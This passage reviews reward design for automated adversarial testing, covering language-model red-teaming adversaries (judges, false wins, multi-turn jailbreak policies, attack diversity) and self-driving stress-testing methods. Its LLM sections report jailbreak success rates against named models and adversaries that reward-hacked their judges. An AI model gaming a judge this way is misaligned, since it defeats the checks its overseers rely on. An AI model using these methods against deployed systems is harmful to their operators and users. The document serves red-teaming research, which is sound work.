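Attacks with a positive advantage become more probable, as in other policy-gradient learning. Suppose none of the 12 attacks causes a break. With a pass-or-fail reward, all of them score zero, so every advantage is zero and the adversary learns nothing. Now suppose the judge gives 11 clear refusals a compliance score of 0.95 and one partly cooperative reply 0.5. The rewards are 0.05 for each refusal and 0.5 for the partial success, with a mean of 0.0875. The partial success has an advantage of about +1.8 and each refusal about −0.2, so the adversary shifts towards the attack that partly succeeded.

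The same applies to systems with an input filter. If a message blocked by the filter earned the same reward as one refused by the model, the adversary would get no signal that it had passed the filter. Liu and colleagues therefore give blocked messages the full compliance score of 1 and allow an intermediate score once the model has replied.

With partial credit, the average reward does not show how many breaks the adversary found. Ten replies with a compliance score of 0.3 earn an average reward of 0.7 without a single break, and seven complete breaks plus three complete refusals earn the same average. The reward curve can therefore rise without the adversary finding more failures, so a tester should report the number of breaks separately.

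### False wins

Liu and colleagues examine two ways an attack can earn a reward without causing a genuine failure. The first is by leaving out required content. In one of their tests, the adversary must include a particular piece of personal data in its message, in a form that a detector doesn't detect. If the message omits the data, the detector flags nothing because there is nothing to find, and the attack looks like a successful evasion.

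The second is judging a reply against the wrong objective. In their invented example, the goal is to obtain a recipe for chocolate cake. The reply contains someone's email address and phone number but no recipe, and the judge still records a break. The reply may well violate a privacy policy, but it does not achieve the goal, and an adversary that receives credit for it will learn the wrong lesson about how to do so.

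For missing content, they compared three main ways of checking whether the required data was present. The table shows the results for 800 cases that the adversary generated. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on cases with the data and the accuracy on cases without it.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Data present but missed | Data absent but reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition and matching | 88.0% | 19.0% | 5.0% |
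| Opus 4.8, a general language model | 96.8% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Jev, a model specialised for decisions | 97.3% | 3.0% | 2.5% |

Both kinds of error matter because accepting an empty attack rewards a false win and rejecting a valid one removes a real success from training. Jev beat Opus by only a few cases, and the two were again almost level on 1,200 cases from a public dataset, at 98.3% and 98.1%. Speed is a better reason to choose Jev, whose median time was 180 milliseconds against 3,600 for Opus.

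For the wrong objective, Liu and colleagues compared other judges with verdicts that Opus had already recorded. Laya, a small model that can run locally, agreed with Opus on 52.7% of replies at first and on 92.3% after training on Opus's verdicts. Jev agreed on 80.3% without that training. The two models' rates are not directly comparable, because the other figures reported for them imply that breaks made up about 57% of the replies Jev judged but only about 21% of those Laya judged. A judge that never reported a break would have agreed with Opus on about 79% of the replies Laya judged.

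Agreement with Opus is also a doubtful goal, since Opus makes mistakes. The researchers collected 274 replies that Opus had credited as breaks, although its explanations suggested that something else had gone wrong. One author reviewed them by hand and found that none had achieved the selected goal. Jev rejected 223 of them (81%). A judge that rejected everything would score 100% on this test, but Jev rejected only about a third of the breaks that Opus had credited in the general comparison. This difference suggests that Jev can partly distinguish false breaks from other breaks that Opus credited.

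Liu and colleagues did not report this test for Laya, which learned from Opus's verdicts and may have learned Opus's errors too. They chose the 274 cases for looking suspicious, so the set cannot be used to estimate how common such errors are.

The main limitation is that these checkers and judges were tested only on recorded data. During training, the reward already used a plain text match to withhold credit when the required data was missing, but none of the alternatives replaced that match or the existing judge. It is still unknown whether a better judge would produce a better adversary. Jev accepted 51 of the 274 false wins, and an adversary trained on its verdicts could learn to produce more wins like those.

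### When reward hacking appeared

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained adversaries on judges' verdicts. For each of 15 goals, a large language model wrote five yes-or-no questions, and a judge used them to decide whether a reply had met the goal. The adversary received a reward of −0.2 for output from which no attack could be extracted, 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a success.

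The researchers found no significant examples of reward hacking in this set-up. They had seen more in earlier experiments that trained each adversary on a single goal and took the reward from a rule-based detector. Some of those adversaries repeated an example from their instructions. In the test for malicious software, the detector checked only whether the reply contained code, so an adversary could earn the full reward with a vague request that produced nothing clearly harmful.

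Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions and varied judging questions discouraged such shortcuts. That is plausible, but the two set-ups differed in the number of goals, the instructions and the type of judge, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. The researchers looked for reward hacking by reading examples and did not report a rate.

On the training goals, the best adversary succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the same model before training. On six new goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% before training. A larger model judged success on the training goals, using the same kind of questions as in training, while rule-based detectors judged the new goals. Some of the difference probably reflects harder goals, but some may arise because the adversary had learned to satisfy the judge's questions.

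The experiments also included a small test of relabelling the rewards from −0.2, 0 and 1 to 0, 0.2 and 1, which keeps the same order but makes a success worth slightly less relative to a failed attack. The choice made little difference in the single-goal experiments, but −0.2, 0 and 1 gave better validation results with many goals.

### Severity across goals

Neither reward measures how much harm a success would do. Padmakumar and colleagues' goals include both threats and the harmless codes that people use to test antivirus software, and a success on any of them earns 1. Liu and colleagues' score is graded, but only by how fully a reply broke a policy.

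Multiplying the reward by a severity weight for each goal is a weak remedy with group comparisons, because dividing by the standard deviation removes most of the weight's effect. In the earlier example of 12 attacks, multiplying every reward by 10 raises the advantage of the partial success only from about 1.8 to 3.1. Without the added 0.1 in the formula, the advantage would not change.

A tester can avoid this by applying the weight after calculating the advantages, or by setting severe goals more often. The second option is easier to interpret because the adversary doesn't choose its own goal in either study. Either way, the tester has to decide how many times more effort a severe goal deserves, which can't be worked out from a ranking of the goals.

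## Sparse rewards and ways to guide the search to a first failure

A severity weight has no effect until the adversary has found a failure to apply it to. Failures A, B and C from the comparison of risk formulas have probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.00001, and C is the most severe. If the adversary's first 5,000 runs resemble ordinary use, it will find A about 50 times and B about five times, but it has only a 5% chance of finding C. Raising C's severity weight from 200 to 2 million would change nothing in the 95% of searches that never find C.

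Learning can make C even rarer, because after 50 scrapes a policy-gradient adversary shifts towards the disturbances that produce scrapes. A severity threshold does not help either. If only C meets it, the pass-or-fail reward is sparse, meaning that it is the same in almost every run (all but one in 100,000).

The closest evidence on larger weights comes from network defence. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) trained a defender rather than an adversary. Its simulated company network imposed penalties of 0.1, 1 or 10 points, mostly for break-ins. One experiment raised the two larger penalties tenfold during training, then scored the defenders by the original penalties. Against an attacker that knew the network's layout, the average score was −15.7, not significantly different from the −16.0 achieved by training with the original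 penalties. Against an attacker that had to explore the network, the average was −42.2, worse than the −17.0 from the original training.

Dividing every penalty by 10 did about as badly against the exploring attacker (−43.7), even though this cannot change which policy is best. The size of the rewards can therefore disrupt learning by itself, and it is unclear whether the heavier penalties gave the defender a worse goal or just made training harder. Bates and colleagues also tried a curiosity bonus, a common remedy for sparse rewards that rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. The bonus did not help the defender learn faster or reach a better final score.

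### When likelihood rewards lead away from failure

In adaptive stress testing, the adversary receives a log-probability reward at every step, so this reward is not sparse. But until the adversary finds a failure, it learns from this reward only to behave normally. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, which the reward penalises.

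Suppose a failure requires a sensor error of at least two standard deviations, in the same direction, on each of five steps. An adversary that samples errors from the ordinary model has about a 6 in a billion chance of producing it in a five-step run. None of its early runs fails, so the runs with the smallest errors score highest and the adversary learns to make smaller errors. Once it has halved the spread of its errors, the chance falls to about 3 × 10⁻²³. The fixed penalty for ending safely doesn't help, because every run so far has received it.

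(Koren and Kochenderfer's theoretical formula has the same sign error as the 2020 formulation, but the reward in their experiments is correct.)

Testers usually add a miss distance to distinguish between safe runs, which carries the risks of any proxy measure. Testers who add intermediate rewards also need to know whether those rewards will change the failure the search targets.

### Bonuses that do not change the best policy

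*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), identifies a kind of bonus that is safe in this respect. The tester assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on later rewards. The theorem says that every policy that is optimal with the reward R + F is also optimal with R alone, and vice versa.

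The proof uses Q(s, a), the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γ × Φ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × max over a′ of (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the first equation with R + F as the reward and Q − Φ in place of Q. The bonus therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same.

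Other bonuses carry no such guarantee. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the cyclist does best by going back and forth forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, each step away subtracts 3 points, so the loop loses 2 points, as it would without the bonus. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards its goal but not penalised for driving away, circled its starting point.

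A pedestrian at the crosswalk who earned points for approaching the car and lost none for retreating could learn to step in and out of the road.

Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as using Φ as the agent's initial estimate of each state's value. A good potential therefore gives the agent better initial estimates. This can determine which failure a short search reaches first, but it cannot change which failure the reward ranks highest.

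A tester who wants a severe failure to outrank a more likely mild one therefore has to put severity into the true reward, rather than into the potential. In an earlier example, the most likely scrape scored −30 and the most likely fatal crash −35. Suppose the tester gives a potential of 100 to states in which the car is fast and close to the pedestrian, and zero to all others, including the states where runs end. With no discount, the fatal run gains 100 when it enters such a state and loses 100 when it ends, so it still scores −35 and ranks below the scrape.

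### Where a run ends

Setting the potential to zero at the end of every run is essential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the bonuses over a run of N steps. Every intermediate potential cancels, which leaves

return with bonus = original return + γᴺ × Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The starting term is the same whatever the agent does, but the final term depends on where the run ends. In an example from Grześ, one end state earns 100 and has a potential of 10, while another earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the first is worth 110 and the second 1,000, so the agent prefers the worse one. The condition applies wherever a run stops, including at a time limit.

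In the fatal-crash example, leaving the potential at 100 when the run ended would raise the crash's score to 65. The crash would then rank first, but the bonus would be acting as a severity reward with an arbitrary scale.

### A bonus for closing distance

In their 2021 report on driving risk, Moss and colleagues added a bonus of this form to adaptive stress testing. The potential was the negative of the distance between the centres of the two road users, with no discount, so the bonus at each step was the distance closed during that step. They call this bonus the closure rate, and they use the same name for the impact speed by which they measure severity.

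The bonus over a run adds up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so it does not reward fast impacts. If two vehicles start 40 metres apart and their centres are 4 metres apart when they touch, the adversary earns 36 points whether they close the gap in three steps of 12 metres or twelve steps of 3 metres.

The potential also fails Grześ's condition, because the distance between centres is not zero when a run ends. Combined with the original reward, which already subtracted the miss distance from safe runs, the totals are:

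- Safe run: sum of log p − 2 × final distance + starting distance
- Collision: sum of log p − final distance + starting distance

The penalty for missing has doubled, and collisions now score higher when the centres are closer together. A side-on collision with the centres 2 metres apart would gain 2.5 points over a nose-to-tail collision at 4.5 metres, enough to outrank it even if the nose-to-tail collision were up to 12 times as probable. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every run would remove both effects.

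Moss and colleagues compared tree search with and without the bonus in six driving scenarios, using 1,000 episodes and five random seeds for each. The driving program was a standard traffic model.

| Scenario | Failure rate without bonus | Failure rate with bonus | First failure without bonus | First failure with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 34.1% | 34.1% | 58.6 | 58.6 |
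| Head-on turn | 17.0% | 17.1% | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| Left turn | 74.7% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Stopping on a highway | 7.5% | 8.6% | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| Merging onto a highway | 9.3% | 10.1% | 383.6 | 292.3 |
| Pedestrian crosswalk | 74.3% | 69.7% | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The paper concludes that a potential-based bonus can generally help, but these results support that only weakly. The bonus is meant to speed up the search, yet in five of the six scenarios the average first failure came at exactly the same episode with and without it. The changes in failure rate are small compared with the spread between seeds, which was 11 percentage points at the crosswalk with the bonus and 16 in highway merging.

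Even the gain in highway merging is doubtful. The average of five whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.2, so the reported average of 292.3 episodes with the bonus seems to cover only three or four of the five searches, probably because the others found no failure. If each missing search counted as 1,000 episodes, the average would be at least 434, which is worse than the 384 without the bonus.

The search method may explain why the bonus did so little. Tree search updates its estimates only after a run ends, so they depend on the total bonus from each point to the end of the run. From a given point, that total varies between runs only with the final distance, which the original reward already included. A learner that updates after every step might benefit more. But according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most reports of faster learning come from grid-worlds and other simple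 systems, and most successes in robotics have used direct bonuses without the theorem's guarantee.

### Go-Explore: saving partial progress

Instead of adding a bonus, Koren and Kochenderfer changed how the adversary explores. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must complete many steps before scoring. The algorithm keeps a collection of saved points and repeats four steps:

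1. Choose a saved point at random, favouring those with a high estimated value and those it has seldom chosen or visited.
2. Reset the simulator and replay the disturbances that led to that point.
3. Continue from there with random disturbances.
4. Save each new point, and replace an old one if the new route to it scores better or is shorter.

Suppose a failure requires five correct choices in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance. Starting from the beginning every time takes 100,000 attempts on average. A search that saved each partial success and always resumed from the furthest one would need about 50 attempts. Go-Explore cannot identify the furthest point with certainty, so its gain is smaller.

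The simulator's state was hidden, so Koren and Kochenderfer identified each saved point by its step number and the rounded value of its latest disturbance. Two runs with the pedestrian in different places can therefore share a saved point, and one may overwrite the other.

They tested three versions of the crosswalk. In the easy version, ordinary behaviour led to a collision and the reward included the miss distance. The medium version placed the pedestrian 6 metres from the centre of the car's lane instead of 4 and removed the miss distance from the reward. The hard version also halved the time step, which doubled the number of disturbances in a run from 50 to 100.

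| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient learning | Found failures, the most likely of the three methods | None | None |
| Tree search | Found failures | Found failures, more likely than Go-Explore's | None |
| Go-Explore | Found failures, the least likely | Found failures | Found failures |

Go-Explore ranks failures the same way as the other methods, so its benefit is finding a failure at all when the run is long and the reward gives no guidance. Where tree search also succeeded, the failures it found were more likely to occur than Go-Explore's. A second phase of training improved the failures from every method, but its batches were ten times as large as those in the original searches, so some of the improvement may have come from extra computation.

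### Working backwards from a known failure

That second phase was the backward algorithm, which trains an adversary from a single example of a failure. Training starts a few steps before the end of the example, where the adversary has little left to do. Once the adversary can cause the failure from there, training moves to an earlier starting point, and this repeats until it can cause the failure from the beginning. Random variation during training lets it find a better failure than the example.

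Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, used this method to reduce time spent running slow, detailed simulators. They found a failure in a simple, fast simulator and used it as the example in the detailed one. Training began ten steps from the end of the example and moved back four steps after each batch that contained a failure. If five consecutive moves back produced no failure, they rejected the example as an artefact of the simple simulator.

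The table shows the number of simulation steps needed to find a failure in four versions of the crosswalk, each with a different simplification.

| Simplification | Detailed simulator, searched directly | Detailed simulator, working backwards | Simple simulator, to find the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
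| No tracking software | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| Much simpler perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

Working backwards needed between 4.7% and 44% as many steps in the detailed simulator. In the first three cases the total number of steps increased, so the method saves time only when steps in the simple simulator run much faster, as they often do. In a demonstration on NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator, the method took 10 hours to run 4,060 steps. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours.

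Starting with the network already trained in the simple simulator further reduced the number of steps in the detailed simulator, to as few as 2,750, in the three cases where this was possible. But Koren and colleagues report that in other trials this method found no failure, although training from scratch did. They suggest the trained network may already vary its disturbances too little to explore.

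The backward algorithm searches near the example, so it can change which failures the tester finds. Koren and colleagues warn that it may miss failures that have no close counterpart in the simple simulator. They consider this acceptable when the aim is to find one likely, instructive failure, but not when estimating the total probability of failure. A tester could try to use the same bias to find more severe failures, by starting from a mild crash and adding severity to the reward, but the reward in Koren and colleagues' experiments used only likelihood.

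### Learned rollouts

Tree search normally finishes each run with random disturbances, a stage known as the rollout. Moss and colleagues instead had a network choose these disturbances, after training it by policy gradient to cause collisions. Two of the network's three versions received only the distance between the vehicles or the rate at which it was shrinking, so that they would not need the simulator's full state.

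In the highway-stopping scenario, the failure rate rose from 7.5% to between 98% and 100%, and every search found a failure in its first episode. However, the searches began only after the network had been trained with policy gradients, and that training had already found a first failure within 4 to 19 episodes, so the learned rollouts were reusing an earlier discovery.

The failures found with learned rollouts were no more likely than those found with random ones. The best log-probability averaged 0.72 with random rollouts and between −0.14 and 0.44 with learned ones, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. (Values can be positive because these are probability densities.) Learned rollouts did find far more likely failures than the network alone, whose best failures had log-probabilities between −155 and −791.

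When Moss and colleagues later used learned rollouts in all six scenarios, the failure rate was higher in every scenario than in earlier tests of the same driving program with random rollouts. The best failure was less likely in five of the six, and in the left turn the average log-probability fell from −45 to −344. The two sets of tests may have differed in other settings, but the pattern suggests the trained network steered the search back towards failures already found. The reward still ranked failures the same way, so a longer search might have found the more likely ones.

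### Dangerous moments chosen by people

In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) replaced the likelihood term. Their adversary controlled the eight vehicles nearest to a self-driving car on a simulated highway. It gave each vehicle one of five commands, such as "brake" or "change lane left". They had no suitable probability model for these commands.

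People first labelled recorded moments as dangerous or safe. A neural network learned to predict these labels and to estimate how uncertain each prediction was. At each step, the adversary's reward was

(1 − σ²) × β × μ + σ² × h

where μ is the network's average estimate that the moment is dangerous, σ² is the variance of that estimate, β sets the scale, and h is a simple measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead. When the network is uncertain, the reward relies more on distance. A run that ends without a collision receives a reward of minus infinity.

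They judged the results by a separate set of driving-safety rules. In one starting configuration, the median share of unsafe moments in a failing run rose from 21% with the distance measure alone to 32% with the human labels. Using the driving program's value estimates as the signal instead produced little improvement.

This method changes which failure ranks first, because its reward is not potential-based and leaves out likelihood. It also adds reward for every dangerous moment before the crash, so a run with 20 such moments can outrank a run with five, even if the run with five ends in a much faster impact. The rise from 21% to 32% therefore shows that the adversary found more dangerous driving, which is what it was rewarded for. Du and Driggs-Campbell did not measure whether the crashes were more severe or whether the search found its first crash sooner.

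### Training only on critical moments

University of Michigan researchers, including Shuo Feng, used dense reinforcement learning to train the vehicles around a car under test, according to Mcity, the university's centre for testing automated vehicles. The method keeps dangerous moments in the training data, such as when a driver runs a red light, and discards the long periods in which other road users behave as expected. It then joins the remaining moments together, so that the result of each one still affects the value of those before it.

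If only five of the 1,000 decisions before a crash mattered, ordinary training spreads the credit over all 1,000, while dense training assigns it to those five.

In 2023 the researchers reported tests of a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic around it. Their trained traffic made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At 1,000 times faster, a year of continuous driving would take about nine hours.

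The method was meant to estimate crash rates without bias, so it is supposed to change how soon failures appear but not their relative frequency in the final estimate. This depends on correctly identifying the critical moments. If the method removes an ordinary-looking lane change that begins a crash, the adversary cannot learn to make that lane change. How much to weight severity is a separate choice.

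### Attacks that take several messages

An adversary that talks to a language model faces a similar problem. It may need several messages to obtain one harmful reply, and each message contains many words, so it is hard to tell from a score at the end which choices helped. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) divides the task between two policies. A high-level policy reads the conversation and the goal and writes a short guide, such as a persona or a line of questioning. A low-level policy then writes the message.

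After each reply, a judge model estimates the probability that the reply is unsafe and the probability that the adversary's own message is unsafe. The high-level reward is the reply's probability minus the message's. A reply rated 0.9 after a message rated 0.8 earns 0.1, whereas a reply rated 0.7 after a message rated 0.1 earns 0.6. The high-level policy also learns to estimate the value of later turns, so it can choose a message that earns no immediate reward. To give credit to individual words, the method hides influential ones, one or two at a time, and measures how much the score changes.

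They tested the adversary on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with up to five turns per attempt. In this comparison, the model saw only the latest message.

| Version of the adversary | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Both policies trained | 75.2% |
| Only the low-level policy trained, with untrained guides | 47.0% |
| Only the high-level policy trained | 40.7% |
| Low-level policy alone, without guides | 31.2% |
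| Neither policy trained | 2.1% |

The untrained guides account for about a third of the gain from 31.2% to 75.2%, so some of the benefit comes from varying the instructions rather than from learning a long-term strategy. When the tested model could see the whole conversation, the full method succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the best rival method. Against GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, the full method succeeded 41.0% of the time and the best rival 20.0%.

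The two-level structure helps the adversary succeed sooner, but the method also changes which attacks it finds. Subtracting the message's own score favours attacks that look harmless, and the full method produced more varied attacks than the low-level policy alone. Neither effect makes the replies more severe. Belaire and colleagues reward the probability that a reply is unsafe, so a reply the judge scores as certain to be a minor violation earns more than one it scores as 70% likely to be a catastrophic violation.

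## Unavoidable and repeated failures

A search can find a severe failure that gives engineers nothing new to fix, either because no system could have prevented it or because they have already seen many like it. Severity does not measure avoidability, which is whether a better system under test could have prevented a failure, or diversity, which is whether a set of failures includes several failure modes with different causes.

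Whether a crash was avoidable depends on how early a better driving system is allowed to behave differently. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 5 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. Even if the car brakes instantly at 8 metres per second squared, it hits the pedestrian at about 38 kilometres per hour. The crash may be fatal, and no improvement in the car's braking would prevent it. But if the car had slowed to 20 kilometres per hour beside the van, it could have stopped in 4.7 metres, even with a half-second delay before braking.

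Suppose a driving program fails to recognise pedestrians carrying umbrellas, and the adversary returns a thousand fatal crashes with different umbrellas, walking speeds and sensor errors. Every crash is severe and avoidable, but they all have the same cause, and one would have been enough to find the bug.

A tester can replay failures to check whether they were avoidable and whether they share a cause. A failure was avoidable if a better system survives the same disturbances, and several failures share a cause if repairing one bug makes them all disappear. But the tester may not have a better system, and repairs take time, so most rewards rely on approximations.

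### Why a reward maximiser repeats itself

Let q(f) be the probability that the adversary produces failure f, and R(f) the reward for it. The expected reward is

sum over all f of q(f) × R(f)

This average cannot exceed the highest single reward, and it reaches that value only if the adversary always produces a failure with the highest reward. Suppose one failure has a reward of 100 and another, with a different cause, has a reward of 99. An adversary that alternates between them averages 99.5, while one that repeats the first averages 100. The adversary gets no extra reward for finding the second failure.

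Raising the severity weight changes which failure earns the highest reward, but the adversary still has an incentive to repeat that failure. In the earlier example of three failures, an adversary with a low severity weight repeats failure A, and one with a higher weight repeats failure C. A search that returns a list of its best trajectories has a similar problem, because a slightly altered copy of the best one usually scores almost as well. A tester can force some variety by assigning many goals, as Padmakumar and colleagues did, but the adversary has the same incentive to repeat itself within each goal.

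Sampling failures in proportion to their reward, instead of maximising reward, reduces repetition less than one might expect. If one bug has a thousand variants, another has only one, and all the variants have the same reward, 99.9% of the samples will still come from the first bug.

Language-model adversaries show this narrowing. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an adversary three times with a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. By the end of training, the average distance in meaning between attacks written for the same goal had fallen by 37% to 39%, while the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

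A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause of the narrowing. From the first round of training, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. New attacks that most resembled an earlier success succeeded 10 to 14 percentage points more often than the rest. The reward therefore kept pushing the adversary towards an already narrow group of attacks. In one run, 83% to 88% of the late attacks began with the same four words. Tava ran each condition only once and did not test a different reward, so the evidence supports this explanation but does not prove it.

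### Rewarding fault and dissimilarity

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed that adaptive stress testing tended to find collisions the car could not avoid, and to find the same kind repeatedly. They tried to correct these problems in the crosswalk scenario by writing a separate reward for each.

The reward for fault uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. Under these rules, a situation is dangerous when two road users are closer than a safe distance both along the road and across it. Each must then respond properly, for example by braking at a minimum rate. If a car with no reaction delay approaches someone who is not moving along the road, the safe distance along the road is

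v² / (2b)

where v is the car's speed and b is the minimum braking rate.

Let f_imp be the fraction of time steps in which the car responded improperly, and f_crit a threshold that the tester chooses. The reward is:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Collision with f_imp above f_crit | 0 |
| Run ended without such a collision | −α − β × f_imp |
| Any other step | −(Mahalanobis distance of the disturbance) |

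A collision in which the car drove properly no longer counts as a failure. The middle line replaces the usual miss distance, on the assumption that improper driving tends to precede a collision. As printed, however, it lowers the reward when the car drives less properly, which is the opposite of the stated aim, so the sign before β should be positive. It is unclear from the results whether the software had the same error, because the new definition of failure would by itself favour improper driving.

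Corso and colleagues trained a policy-gradient adversary with each reward, drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from each adversary and kept the collisions. With the standard reward, the car was not at fault in the most common kind of collision. In one example, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed. With the fault reward, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one collision, sensor errors led the car to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping.

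The reward counts improper steps without checking whether a proper response would have prevented the collision. A car that brakes late for a pedestrian it would have hit anyway is therefore at fault in an unavoidable crash. A car can also be faultless in a crash that was avoidable. Under the rules used in this study, the car that passes the parked van at 50 kilometres per hour does nothing wrong before the pedestrian appears, although a slower car would have stopped in time.

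Corso and colleagues warn that the numbers in the rules also affect which failures the search finds. They set the minimum braking rate along the road to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, which gives a safe distance of 9.1 metres at 11.2 metres per second. A gentler rate of 0.4 would give 16 metres. Suppose a car holds that speed until it is 12 metres from a pedestrian standing in its lane, then brakes hard. It has driven properly under the first setting and improperly under the second, so whether a collision counts as a failure could depend on the setting.

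For the dissimilarity reward, the researchers used two cars, one following the other, and two pedestrians crossing from opposite sides. The method divides each trajectory into n segments and finds the centre of each segment. If c₁ᵢ and c₂ᵢ are the centres of segment i in trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, the dissimilarity is the average distance between matching centres:

D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n) × sum over i of the distance between c₁ᵢ and c₂ᵢ

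When a trajectory τ reaches the failure set, the adversary receives

(γ/μ) × sum over j from 1 to μ of D(τ, τⱼ)

instead of zero. Here τ₁ to τ_μ are the best failures found so far, up to a maximum number, and γ sets the size of the bonus. The rest of the standard reward stays the same. Tree search ran for the same number of iterations with each reward and returned 25 failures each time.

| Type of failure | Standard reward | Dissimilarity reward |
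|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Between the two cars | 0 | 6 |

With the standard reward, the search kept finding one failure, in which the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to it. The dissimilarity reward also found cases in which the lead car braked too little and cases in which the second car followed too closely. These ten failures are an improvement because each points to a possible weakness in the driving program. But the table describes only one set of 25 for each reward, so another search might give a different split.

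The pedestrians still caused the other 15, which is unsurprising because the dissimilarity reward does not depend on fault. Corso and colleagues tested the two rewards separately and left combining them to future work. Combining them would remove the reward for collisions in which the car had driven properly.

Because the formula averages dissimilarity over earlier failures, it can reward an exact copy of an old failure as much as a new one. Suppose the search has found two failures whose paths lie 10 metres apart. A new failure halfway between them is 5 metres from each, so its average dissimilarity is 5. An exact copy of either old failure is 0 metres from one and 10 from the other, so its average is also 5. A reward based on the distance to the nearest earlier failure would be 0 for the copy and 5 for the new failure.

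### Replaying a crash with another driver

Later work on driving has tried to measure avoidability more directly. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) calls a scenario interesting if the car had at least one way to avoid the collision. It estimates that an ideal system could have avoided more than 90% of the generated accidents by acting about two seconds before impact.

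Simple rules for avoidability can be badly wrong. For a collision to count as avoidable in the two-second test of Ghazal and colleagues, the car must at some moment have had 5 metres of space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than

v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

Suppose a car drives at a steady 30 metres per second into a stationary lorry, with no room to swerve. Two seconds before impact it is 60 metres away, but the formula requires 70.7 metres. The crash therefore counts as unavoidable, even if the lorry had been visible for a kilometre. Ghazal and colleagues describe their thresholds as rough choices and the label as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

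*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) calls a collision avoidable if the car's camera and laser sensor both detected the other road user in at least 90% of the 60 frames before impact, and excludes all other collisions from its analysis. If detection depends on the car's own recognition software, the analysis leaves out collisions in which the car failed to notice a pedestrian in plain view.

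Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, come closest to the replay test. They keep the adversary's trajectory fixed and let a model of a careful, competent driver, based on a UN regulation, control the car's braking. If the model avoids the collision, the original car could have avoided it too. Because the result depends on the driver model, they repeat the test with a Japanese driver model and with RSS. The table gives the percentage of collisions that each model avoided for their method (CARS) and three other scenario generators.

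| Generator | UN-based model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1 | 36.4 | 15.0 |
| SafeSim | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| CARS | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 |

All three models avoided 73.8% of the CARS collisions, and all three failed to avoid 2.2%. A simpler version of the CARS adversary produced almost the same spread of severity, measured by how hard the UN-based model had to brake, but the UN-based model avoided only 45.2% of the collisions from this simpler version. An adversary can therefore produce a good range of severities even when many of its crashes tell engineers little.

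CARS rewards the agent for approaching the car, closing in from the side and colliding. The reward has no term for whether the careful driver would have avoided the collision, so the replay checks the failures after the search instead of guiding it. The driver models also only brake, so they cannot avoid a collision when doing so requires steering. This may help explain why the UN-based model avoided only 57.5% of collisions at roundabouts.

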